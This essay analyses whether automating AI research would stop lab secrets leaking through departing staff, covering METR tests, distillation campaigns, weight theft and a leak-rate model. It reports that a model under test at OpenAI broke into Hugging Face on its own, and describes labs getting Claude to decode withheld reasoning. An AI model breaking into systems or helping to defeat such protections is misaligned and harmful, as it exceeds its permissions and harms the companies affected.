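He also expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. But in 2026 the best open models have stayed about four months behind the best closed ones. Even if inferior methods caused that whole gap, four months of progress at the rate he assumed would be equivalent to only about one and a half times as much computing power. He thought secrecy could secure an advantage of 10 to 100 times.

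Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked. Public evidence suggests that publication, independent work and distillation explain more of it than leaks do, but successful spying can stay hidden for years. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, did not confess until January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

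## The argument that AI researchers would end leaks through staff, and how far replacement has gone

Vetting, compartmentalization and lawsuits are meant to stop people from taking secrets out of a lab. Automated research might make these measures less necessary, because fewer people would know the secrets. This idea came from an older dispute about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others.

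### From a 2008 debate to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the point on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected that an AI system able to improve its own design would suddenly become far more capable than anything else in existence. He meant within weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He also expected this to happen inside one project while the others stayed roughly where they were.

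Yudkowsky did not think that copying would prevent one AI system from getting far ahead of the others. He argued that systems built to different designs could not simply exchange parts, and that a system improving itself quickly could turn a small head start into an enormous one.

Hanson thought AI would progress like most industries, through many small improvements made in different places. Projects would sell or share some of these, and imitators would copy others. He also expected designs to converge on common standards, which would make parts easier to exchange. A project that traded with others would then do better than one that didn't.

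The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the question to employees in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the past technology races he looked at, such as those to build an atomic bomb and launch a satellite, the runner-up had usually followed within a few years. He thought the importance of such a lead in AI would depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together. If it took months or a few years, either could happen.

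Followers normally benefit from imitating the leader, but Bostrom saw two reasons why imitation might help them less when the lead is large. A follower that had fallen too far behind might no longer be able to use the leader's methods, much as Cohen and Levinthal argued about firms that stop investing in research. A dominant leader might also be better able to prevent leaks.

Trade secrets are hard to keep partly because employees have interests of their own. Bostrom pointed out that the parts of an AI system need not, so competitors would have nobody to poach or bribe. He was describing a system that largely ran its own project, and he accepted that the usual problems would remain while people were in charge. He also devoted much of the book to the danger that an AI system's goals might differ from its makers'. A system whose parts cooperate with each other might still work against the lab,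 so their cooperation does not guarantee that the lab's secrets are safe.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on the website LessWrong, lists a second debate in 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014. Hanson wrote that post after reading Bostrom's book and still saw no reason to expect one small project to outpace the rest of the world.

Developments since then mostly support Hanson's view. Nearly all frontier labs build on the transformer, which Google published, and leading models keep first place for a median of only seven weeks. But several labs stopped publishing their main methods after 2022. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were also writing about a stage when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and short leads before that stage are limited evidence about what would happen during it.

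### Why an AI workforce might keep secrets better

The 2025 post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives a more detailed version of Bostrom's point about employees. It discusses whether a company could hide from the public that its AI systems had begun to improve AI extremely fast. The post argues that most of the workforce would be AI systems, in response to the common objection that hundreds of employees would know and some of them would talk.

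The author asks readers to imagine working on a secret military project in North Korea. They could not leave for years, would face regular lie-detector tests, and would know that officials monitored their conversations and read their notes. This would make people miserable and probably less productive. The author thinks a lab could impose similar restrictions on AI systems quite cheaply, because they are software and have no legal rights.

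An automated researcher cannot resign and join a competitor such as Meta, so knowledge held only by AI systems cannot leak through departing staff. People at the lab can still take what they know to a new employer, and they will know a good deal for as long as they read the results and decide what to do next.

The changeover could also cause leaks. A lab that dismissed its researchers would release everything they knew to competitors at once. The author suggests moving them to other projects, which would avoid a suspicious exodus. They could still resign, but if inside access gives only about 2.5 months of foresight, much of what they knew about particular methods would soon be out of date.

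A lab can record everything an automated researcher reads and writes, but human researchers think and talk in places where their employer cannot listen. The records would contain a full account of the lab's methods, so the lab would have to guard them closely. The author expects that a secretive lab would also use AI systems to monitor its remaining employees' computers and identify potential whistleblowers. Such monitoring might have caught Linwei Ding earlier, but employees would still remember what they had learned.

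A person who moves between secret projects takes her knowledge of the first to the second, which is why RAND's strictest security level forbids anyone to work in more than one of the most secret compartments. A lab could avoid this problem by using an AI system on one project, deleting its notes and starting a fresh copy on the next. But researchers need to remember what they learned, especially which experiments failed. A lab that erased those lessons would repeat the failures, so it would probably store the lessons in files or use them to train later models. Erasure would then limit what any one copy could reveal, but the knowledge would stay in the lab.

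The author also proposes giving employees AI assistants that have access to more information than the employees do and can release it to them as they need it. This might reduce one of the main drawbacks of compartmentalization, that researchers cannot tell what they are missing.

### A few people who direct thousands of AI workers

The author's most important suggestion about leaks through staff is that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. Fewer people would then know the lab's methods and be able to take them to another employer.

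The benefit depends on how many departures a competitor needs. Suppose that 500 people know a method and that each has a 2 per cent chance of joining a competitor in any year. About ten of them will do so, and it is almost certain that at least one will. If only 50 people know the method, the chance that at least one joins a competitor during the year is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If one person's leaving were enough to do damage, cutting the number of people by nine-tenths would therefore still leave a 64 per cent chance of that happening each year. With ten people left, the chance would be about 18 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that competitors would not try harder to recruit the few who remained, though they probably would.

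One person has sometimes known enough to reproduce a technology elsewhere, as Samuel Stölzel did at Vienna's porcelain factory and Samuel Slater did at Rhode Island's cotton mill. By contrast, the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos each knew only part of the work. A scientist who had directed a lab's entire research programme through AI systems would probably have fewer gaps in her knowledge than they did.

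A researcher who changes employers might also understand her old lab's work less well. If AI systems choose the details, write the code and interpret the measurements, she may know only that a method works and roughly what it does. Her new employer might then have as little success as the laboratories that tried to learn how to build a laser from someone who had never built one, unless its own AI systems could work out what she did not know.

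According to the 2025 post, a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely overall, because foreign intelligence services would be looking for signs of one, huge data centres are visible from space, and companies need to impress investors. These obstacles make it harder for a lab to hide that it is progressing quickly, but they reveal little about its methods, which it could still protect.

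### Would the gossip stop?

Buck Shlegeris thinks gossip might stop once AI systems greatly speed up research at one AI company. If the company was confident of its lead, it could keep its best models for its own research and sell weaker ones, so outsiders would know less about what it had. He also notes that two months of inside information would cover much more progress if research moved faster.

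Shlegeris bases his forecast mainly on the company's motive for secrecy and does not assume that it would employ fewer researchers. He explains why the company would delay releases better than why its employees would stop talking to their friends, since the employees would also have more exciting news to share. He expects some pressure for openness from regulators and employees. A Californian law, for example, requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

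OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how much AI contributes to their work, but in November 2026 Anthropic removed a large amount of evidence from an outside assessment of its research. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly how fast these labs are progressing, but not which methods are responsible.

### How well AI systems did research in late 2026

These arguments assume that AI systems will take over most research. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. In METR's original chart, time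 horizons doubled about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Most of those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that the update also covered work that requires more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is much closer to a senior researcher's job than fixing a program, so these failures matter for replacement even though there are few of them.

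In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research judgement separately from programming. They gave a model a research problem and asked it to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second AI system, kept the same throughout the study, wrote the code and reported the results. The eight problems included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours.

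For comparison, 24 human experts worked on the same problems under the same limits, with at least two on each problem. Many had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem and calculated:

Compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach it

A model that took 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 would have a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

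This is a strong result, since judgement about experiments is part of the tacit knowledge that makes an experienced researcher worth hiring. But Jaffe and Sherburn also found several reasons to doubt that the models could replace such a person:

- The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not speed up.
- The best human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
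- When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could have been due to chance, and the human experts never tried this harder version, but real research seldom comes with a reliable score.
- The researchers chose the problems. They did not test whether a model could tell which problems were worth solving.

They also looked for new ideas. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component missing from the existing literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. However, none of the human submissions did either. The experts mostly combined known methods, which was probably sensible with 40 hours on one chip. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people are better at inventing methods, and it cannot show that models can invent them.

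The experiment's design also bears on what a departing supervisor could take with her. The model in charge never saw any code and described its experiments only in general terms, but on problems of this size that was enough for the second system to carry them out. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved by giving instructions.

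A supervisor who knew only the outline of her lab's methods might therefore still be very useful to a competitor with good AI systems. She could not pass on a method that nobody at the lab could describe, and training a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips involves many details that the study did not test. But a simple idea that leads to a large improvement could be easier to pass on than it is today, because the competitor would need fewer skilled people to make it work.

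Opus 5.5 is also sold to the public, so a lab that is behind can now buy some of the judgement it once had to hire people for, though not another lab's unpublished results. If later models get better at choosing experiments, recruits will be valuable less for their general skill and more for the secrets they know.

### Research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests cannot show how much AI contributes to the work of an actual lab. A small METR team spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

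The estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, though it saw internal data that is not public.

Anthropic sets a threshold of AI-driven acceleration that is meant to give early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further than Anthropic had, calling it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July. METR agreed, however, that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

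But a lab can double its pace without replacing anyone. Researchers who hand their programming to AI systems can try more ideas in a week, and they learn all the results. A person who left such a lab after a year might know of roughly twice as much progress as she would have at the old pace, though her knowledge would go out of date sooner. So acceleration alone does not make departures less important, and a competitor might gain more from a recruit who arrived quickly.

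Anthropic believes it has secrets worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. A cautious company might withhold information that turned out to be of little use, but Anthropic does not appear to share Shlegeris's doubts about how much labs have to hide.

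The METR team saw that evidence before Anthropic removed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team data on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, and the scores of unreleased models. METR's staff presumably agreed to keep this confidential, and nothing suggests that any of it leaked. But their access shows that a lab's secrets can reach people who do not work there. If governments require more outside inspections of automated research, more outsiders could learn such secrets even as labs employ fewer researchers.

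OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. Its employees still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up a system.

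Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws a similar line, describing how the company's employees progress from carrying out tasks that others specify, to working out how to reach a goal, to deciding which problems deserve attention. Claude does well on clearly specified experiments, but Anthropic still finds large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

Both companies have reasons to present their progress favourably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public as making automated self-improvement the core of its business plan. Investors would like to hear that this is going well, and regulators that people remain in control. Nevertheless, both the companies' statements and the outside tests indicate that AI systems are good at carrying out research and getting better at designing experiments, but that people still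 choose most of the goals.

Competitors most want to hire senior researchers, who have good judgement about which ideas to pursue. AI has so far taken over more of the programming than of the work of deciding what to pursue. It could replace many junior staff while senior staff still hold most of the knowledge that matters to a competitor.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection extends a short trend in Anthropic's data, so it could easily be wrong by a year or more. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

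### Labs are still hiring researchers

If labs were already replacing their researchers with AI, their staff numbers should show it. Anthropic had about 300 employees towards the end of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

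These totals cover all employees, including sales staff and lawyers, and Anthropic does not give a separate figure for researchers. But even if researchers had fallen from half of all employees in 2024 to a tenth in 2026, their number would have risen from about 470 to 530. Their number could have fallen only if their share had dropped even more.

Pasricha reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, and the New York Times put the number at more than 1,700 in September 2024. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks job advertisements, counted 749 vacancies at the company on 21 August 2026, including some for researchers. The count is weak evidence of growth, because one of the research advertisements had been open for more than three years and may be a standing invitation to apply.

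Google's parent company does not report DeepMind's staff separately. The best evidence for all three labs is Zeki's comparison of how many researchers and advanced engineers joined and how many left. More joined than left at each lab, by a wide margin at Anthropic and a much narrower one at Google DeepMind.

None of the three has announced that it cut researchers because AI could do their work. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, but Alexandr Wang told employees that smaller teams would make decisions faster. The cuts came a few months after Meta's most expensive hiring campaign, and the company kept recruiting for its newest team.

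AI could have replaced some people even while the labs' staff grew. The labs might have hired even more people without it, and they may need fewer beginners than before. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, but this mainly reflects how much customers spent on its models rather than how many researchers the company needed to build them.

For now, AI seems to make researchers more valuable to their employers. A researcher who can direct several AI systems at once produces more than she could alone, so a lab with enough computing power has good reason to hire more people like her. This could reverse once AI systems choose research goals as well as people do. A lab would then gain little from another supervisor and might prefer to spend the salary on computing.

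Spending does not yet show such a reversal. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on its staff in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, and attributed most of the increase to having more employees. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same six months.

The size of the workforce is also only a rough guide to how many people know a particular secret. A lab could employ 5,000 people and tell only 30 of them how it trains its best model. OpenAI restricted discussion of o1 in this way, and a lab could extend such restrictions without any AI researchers. To end leaks through staff by automating research, a lab would have to let AI systems make discoveries that few or none of its employees learned about. Under OpenAI's stated plan for 2028, people would still supervise the research.

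## Routes that stay open when the researchers are software, and how much longer a secret would last

If only a handful of a lab's employees understood how it trained its best model, competitors would find few people worth hiring for its secrets. They could still break into the lab's computers, train their own models on its products' answers, or work out its methods from its announcements. Automating research also puts more of the lab's skill into files, which a thief can copy.

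### Stolen weights

Thousands of automated researchers can all be copies of one model, so a company that steals the model's weights gains the skill of a whole research staff, whereas hiring a rival's researcher brings only one person's skill. The weights also include any judgement about experiments that the model acquired in training, so the thief gets that judgement without anyone having to put it into words.

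Leopold Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of automated researchers. He argued in Situational Awareness that GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much without the methods used to produce them, but that a country that stole automated researchers could immediately set them to work on building better ones, even if it had been far behind.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher would offer both advantages, since the thief could use it to look for new insights. The weights might also reveal some of the methods its makers used.

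The thief would still need computers, and with a tenth of the lab's chips it could run only about a tenth as many AI workers. They would lack whatever the lab had learned since training the model, unless the thief had taken the lab's records too. But the thief would not need much expertise, because running a model is far easier than training one. Cohen and Levinthal's rule that a follower learns only what its own skills allow therefore applies less to stolen weights than to recruits or stolen recipes.

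The size of a model's weights gives them some protection. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. Sending four terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about nine hours. Limiting the connection to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the transfer to 37 days and give the lab's security staff more time to notice. Such a limit would not stop someone from sending an algorithmic secret, which Toner says may fit in a single sentence.

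### Records of the work

A lab would probably keep extensive records of its AI workers' research, including failed experiments, so that the workers could build on each other's findings. A single intrusion could then expose the results of thousands of projects.

In the past, a thief who took that much material might not have been able to use it. The Soviet secret police had about 10,000 pages of intelligence on the atomic bomb and allowed very few physicists to read them. AI systems can now do much of the reading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose hackers used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The hackers also stole the software kit for a military drone's vision system and within several days had worked out its design, its parts and suppliers, and details of a product its maker had not announced.

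Training a frontier model is much more complicated than building a drone camera, so the hackers' success doesn't show that they could have reproduced a frontier model. But a follower with good AI systems could search a stolen archive for the few experiments that mattered, a task that would once have taken a large team of specialists.

### Distillation

A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a leader's model, without stealing the weights. It may copy abilities this way without ever finding out how the leader produced them.

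The reasoning behind a model's answer is especially useful for training another model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's commercial models. The table gives Llama's scores on two sets of mathematics problems.

| What the small model trained on | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
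| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Questions and a commercial model's reasoning | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

The reasoning helped a great deal on the school problems but only a little on the harder set. Part of the large gain may have come from bringing out an ability the model already had, since Meta's own tuned version of this small model scores higher on the school problems than any version in the table.

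AI companies often show customers only summaries of a model's reasoning. Training the small model on such summaries still helped it, though less than training on the full reasoning did.

Epoch AI studied larger models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. Ordinary models needed several times as much computation in their initial training to match these distilled models on a test of graduate-level science, and a hundred or more times as much to match them on a mathematics test.

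Epoch AI distrusts such large savings because they come from narrow tests. It also considered Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for a sixfold saving at most. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

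A small model can absorb only part of a larger model's ability through distillation. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science test, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent respectively. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own trial-and-error training to match a leader's reasoning across many kinds of task. Toner similarly says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model.

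### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread their requests over many accounts.

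Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new version within 24 hours. Training on the answers would have taken longer, but no company could recruit and settle in a senior researcher in a day.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs, including the original three. It gave these counts for five of them:

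| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic had tried to protect Claude's full reasoning by returning only a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tested more than 12,000 different requests to extract the reasoning and built a larger campaign around the few that worked. Anthropic has since added new defences.

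OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

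All these accusers have a stake in the matter. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that Chinese progress through distillation should not count as evidence against those limits. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven labs.

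Tian is right that distillation is common, since American labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models. That doesn't answer the charge that Chinese labs used false accounts to get around a ban. Still, we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the labs gained. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts and that test scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

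According to SCSP's own figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The American agencies say Chinese companies had been distilling on a large scale since at least late 2024, so the gap grew despite this, though it might have grown more without distillation.

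If the leading lab sells access to its automated researcher, competitors can distill it, which means training their own models on its work to copy some of its research skill. They can't do this if the lab keeps the model to itself. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it had not made available to the general public. But a lab that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling access to it, and would have to pay for its computers some other way.

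### Suppliers that see the work

A lab that does its research with another company's model reveals some of its plans to that company. Chinese labs used Claude for much more than distillation, and this let Anthropic see what they were working on. Alibaba used Claude to develop environments for trial-and-error training and to study new model designs. Zhipu had Claude grade its models' answers and filter its training data. SenseTime used Claude to start and monitor training runs.

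Ordinary customers can sign contracts that limit what a supplier may keep or use, whereas these labs were breaking Anthropic's rules. But even with a contract, the information still reaches the supplier's computers, where an intruder or a disloyal employee might find it. Customers also may not know who their supplier is. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One request came from a Chinese technology company and contained the full specifications and goals of its most important AI programme.

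Knowledge on this route mostly flows towards the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI can use their own models for research, while a lab with weaker models has a strong reason to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Automation could therefore help the leader learn what its followers are doing, even as it makes the leader's own work harder to discover.

Frontier labs still depend on other suppliers, especially for training data. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, Google and OpenAI moved work away from Scale, and press reports said competitors feared that Meta would learn their research plans. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplied training data to several leading American labs. Toner told the Senate that much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models. A lab can cut its staff to a few people and still have hundreds of outsiders preparing material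 that reveals what it is trying to teach its models.

### Hints

A follower may need no files at all if it learns that something works, as the Soviet leadership did from Hiroshima.

The labs that followed OpenAI's o1 are a recent example, and some of them also used less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as many.

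Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think OpenAI gave competitors clues to its direction before o1 came out, by publishing a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and by hiring Noam Brown. Hiring an expert can therefore show competitors what a lab is working on, and a lab that stopped hiring would no longer give them this clue.

Cloutier and colleagues compared open and closed models in three periods and found that the time open models took to catch up roughly halved from each period to the next. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the early version of o1. In the latest period, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These times depend on the tests the researchers chose, partly by personal taste. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on those tests, but the researchers preferred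 Fable for their own work.

Automated research should make hints more valuable. As research labour becomes cheaper, computing time accounts for more of the cost, and a good hint saves computing time. Suppose a leader's result could have come from any of 40 methods, and testing each one would occupy all of a follower's spare chips for a week. AI workers might write the code for all 40 tests in a day, but running them would still take 40 weeks. A remark that ruled out 36 of the methods would save 36 of those weeks.

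Some methods would stay hidden longer because they leave no trace in the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight stays valuable, which depends on when others discover it and when something better replaces it. They think some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years.

### Leaks in which nobody changed jobs

Some leaks from AI companies needed no recruit:

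- Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. The public learned of this only in July 2024, from the New York Times.
- In March 2023, someone put the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on the internet, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.
- Linwei Ding copied Google's files while he still worked there. He had plans to leave, but the copying did not depend on them.
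- In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

This list is incomplete, since spies try not to be noticed and companies have little reason to announce a theft. The cases also differ greatly in importance. Neither set of leaked weights belonged to the best model of its day, and Ding's files mainly concerned chips and data centres. The intrusion at OpenAI is the most relevant case here because the messages were about methods, but no public evidence shows that a competitor used them.

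AI workers might also leak information themselves. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. A system that can break into another company could probably also leak its own lab's information.

### How long a secret would last

A simple model shows how much a lab would gain by closing only the personnel route. Call the expected number of times a year that a given secret reaches a rival by a given route that route's leak rate. Suppose that n people know the secret, that each has a chance m of joining a rival in any year, and that a person who moves has a chance q of passing the secret on in a useful form. The leak rate through departing staff is then n × m × q. Let h be the combined leak rate of all other routes, including independent discovery. If leaks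 happen at random and the rates stay constant, the average time before the secret gets out is:

Expected delay in years = 1 / (nmq + h)

For illustration, take m = 0.15 and q = 0.3. With 50 people, departing staff would leak the secret 2.25 times a year. If h is 2, the other routes leak it every six months on average, and if h is 0.5, every two years. The formula gives these delays:

| People who know the secret | Delay if h = 2 | Delay if h = 0.5 |
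|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 months | 4.4 months |
| 5 | 5.4 months | 16.6 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 24 months |

If the other routes leak often, replacing 45 of the 50 people with AI makes a secret last less than three months longer, and replacing the last five adds less than another month. If the other routes leak rarely, the first change adds about 12 months and the second about seven more. Automation therefore protects secrets best at a lab that already keeps intruders out and whose methods can't be inferred from its products.

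These delays are averages, and many secrets would leak much sooner. When the average delay is 5.4 months, half of all secrets would leak within 3.7 months.

The value of m is probably too high, because SignalFire's retention figures imply that 11 to 20 per cent of recruits left each year, and not all of them joined a rival. If m were 0.02, as in the previous section's illustration, and h were 2, the delay would rise from 5.2 months with 50 people to 5.9 with five. Closing the personnel route would hardly matter, because so little would have leaked through it.

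The history of o1 also suggests that the rates in the table are too high, at least for some secrets. OpenAI seems to have protected its method for about ten months after the first press reports. With 50 people, only about 3 per cent of secrets would last that long if h were 2, and about 10 per cent if h were 0.5. OpenAI may have been lucky, or its restrictions on who could discuss o1 may have kept n small.

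The catch-up times measured by Cloutier and colleagues fit the shorter delays better. If an open developer needs 4.8 to six months to match a closed model, and about three of those go on a training run, it has spent roughly two to three months finding out what to do, which is close to the table's 2.8 months. But the comparison is rough, because matching a model may require several secrets or none. The catch-up times are also counted from a model's release, which may come months after the lab finished training it. They don't show which routes the knowledge took, either. A total of about four leaks a year could come mostly from departing staff, in which case closing that route would help a great deal, or entirely from other routes, in which case it wouldn't help at all.

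### If research also speeds up

Automation would probably make a lab's research faster as well as more secret. If it made research four times as fast, the lab would make as much progress during a delay of 5.4 months as it used to make in 21.6 months.

With h at 2, most of this gain comes from speed. Cutting the number of people from 50 to five would alone lengthen the delay from 2.8 to 5.4 months. Speeding up research without cutting anyone would leave the delay at 2.8 months, but that time would cover as much progress as 11.3 months at the old pace. With h at 0.5, the two changes have about the same effect, since each multiplies the original 4.4 months by roughly four.

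This assumes that only the leader speeds up. A follower with automated researchers would also rediscover methods sooner, raising h. If h also rose fourfold, from 2 to 8, the delay with five people would fall to 1.5 months, equal to 5.8 months of progress at the old pace. With 50 people, the delay would equal 4.7 months of progress. When both sides automate, the leader loses most of what it gained from speed, and closing the personnel route adds only about a month.

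### What could make the formula wrong

People often leave in groups, as Anthropic's founders did, but the formula counts each departure as a separate event. With 50 people and m at 0.15, that means 7.5 moves a year. If people always left in groups of five, there would be 1.5 group departures a year, each with an 83 per cent chance of including someone who could pass the secret on. With h at 2, the average delay would rise from 2.8 months to 3.7. But a group that had worked together could transfer far more than one secret, so each leak would do more damage.

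The rates may also change when a lab automates. Competitors that can't find anyone to hire may spend more on intrusion. If this raised h from 2 to 3, the delay with five people would be 3.7 months instead of 5.4. Competitors could also make very large offers to the five people who remain, each of whom might understand more of the project than a specialist did before. If m rose to 0.5 and q to 0.6, with h still at 2, the delay would be 3.4 months. Either response would undo most of the lab's gain from employing fewer people.

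The leak rate h probably changes over a secret's life. Few people resign in the week they learn something important, and those waiting for shares to vest may stay for a year or more. Once the lab sells a product that uses the method, h jumps because competitors can study the product. Secrets may also leak together, since one stolen archive could reveal a hundred of them.

A long delay is worth less if the secret goes out of date. Suppose a better method replaces the secret one after a year, making further secrecy useless. With h at 0.5, the average useful delay is then 4.1 months with 50 people, 8.5 with five and 9.4 with none, instead of the 4.4, 16.6 and 24 months in the table. Faster research would probably shorten a method's useful life further.

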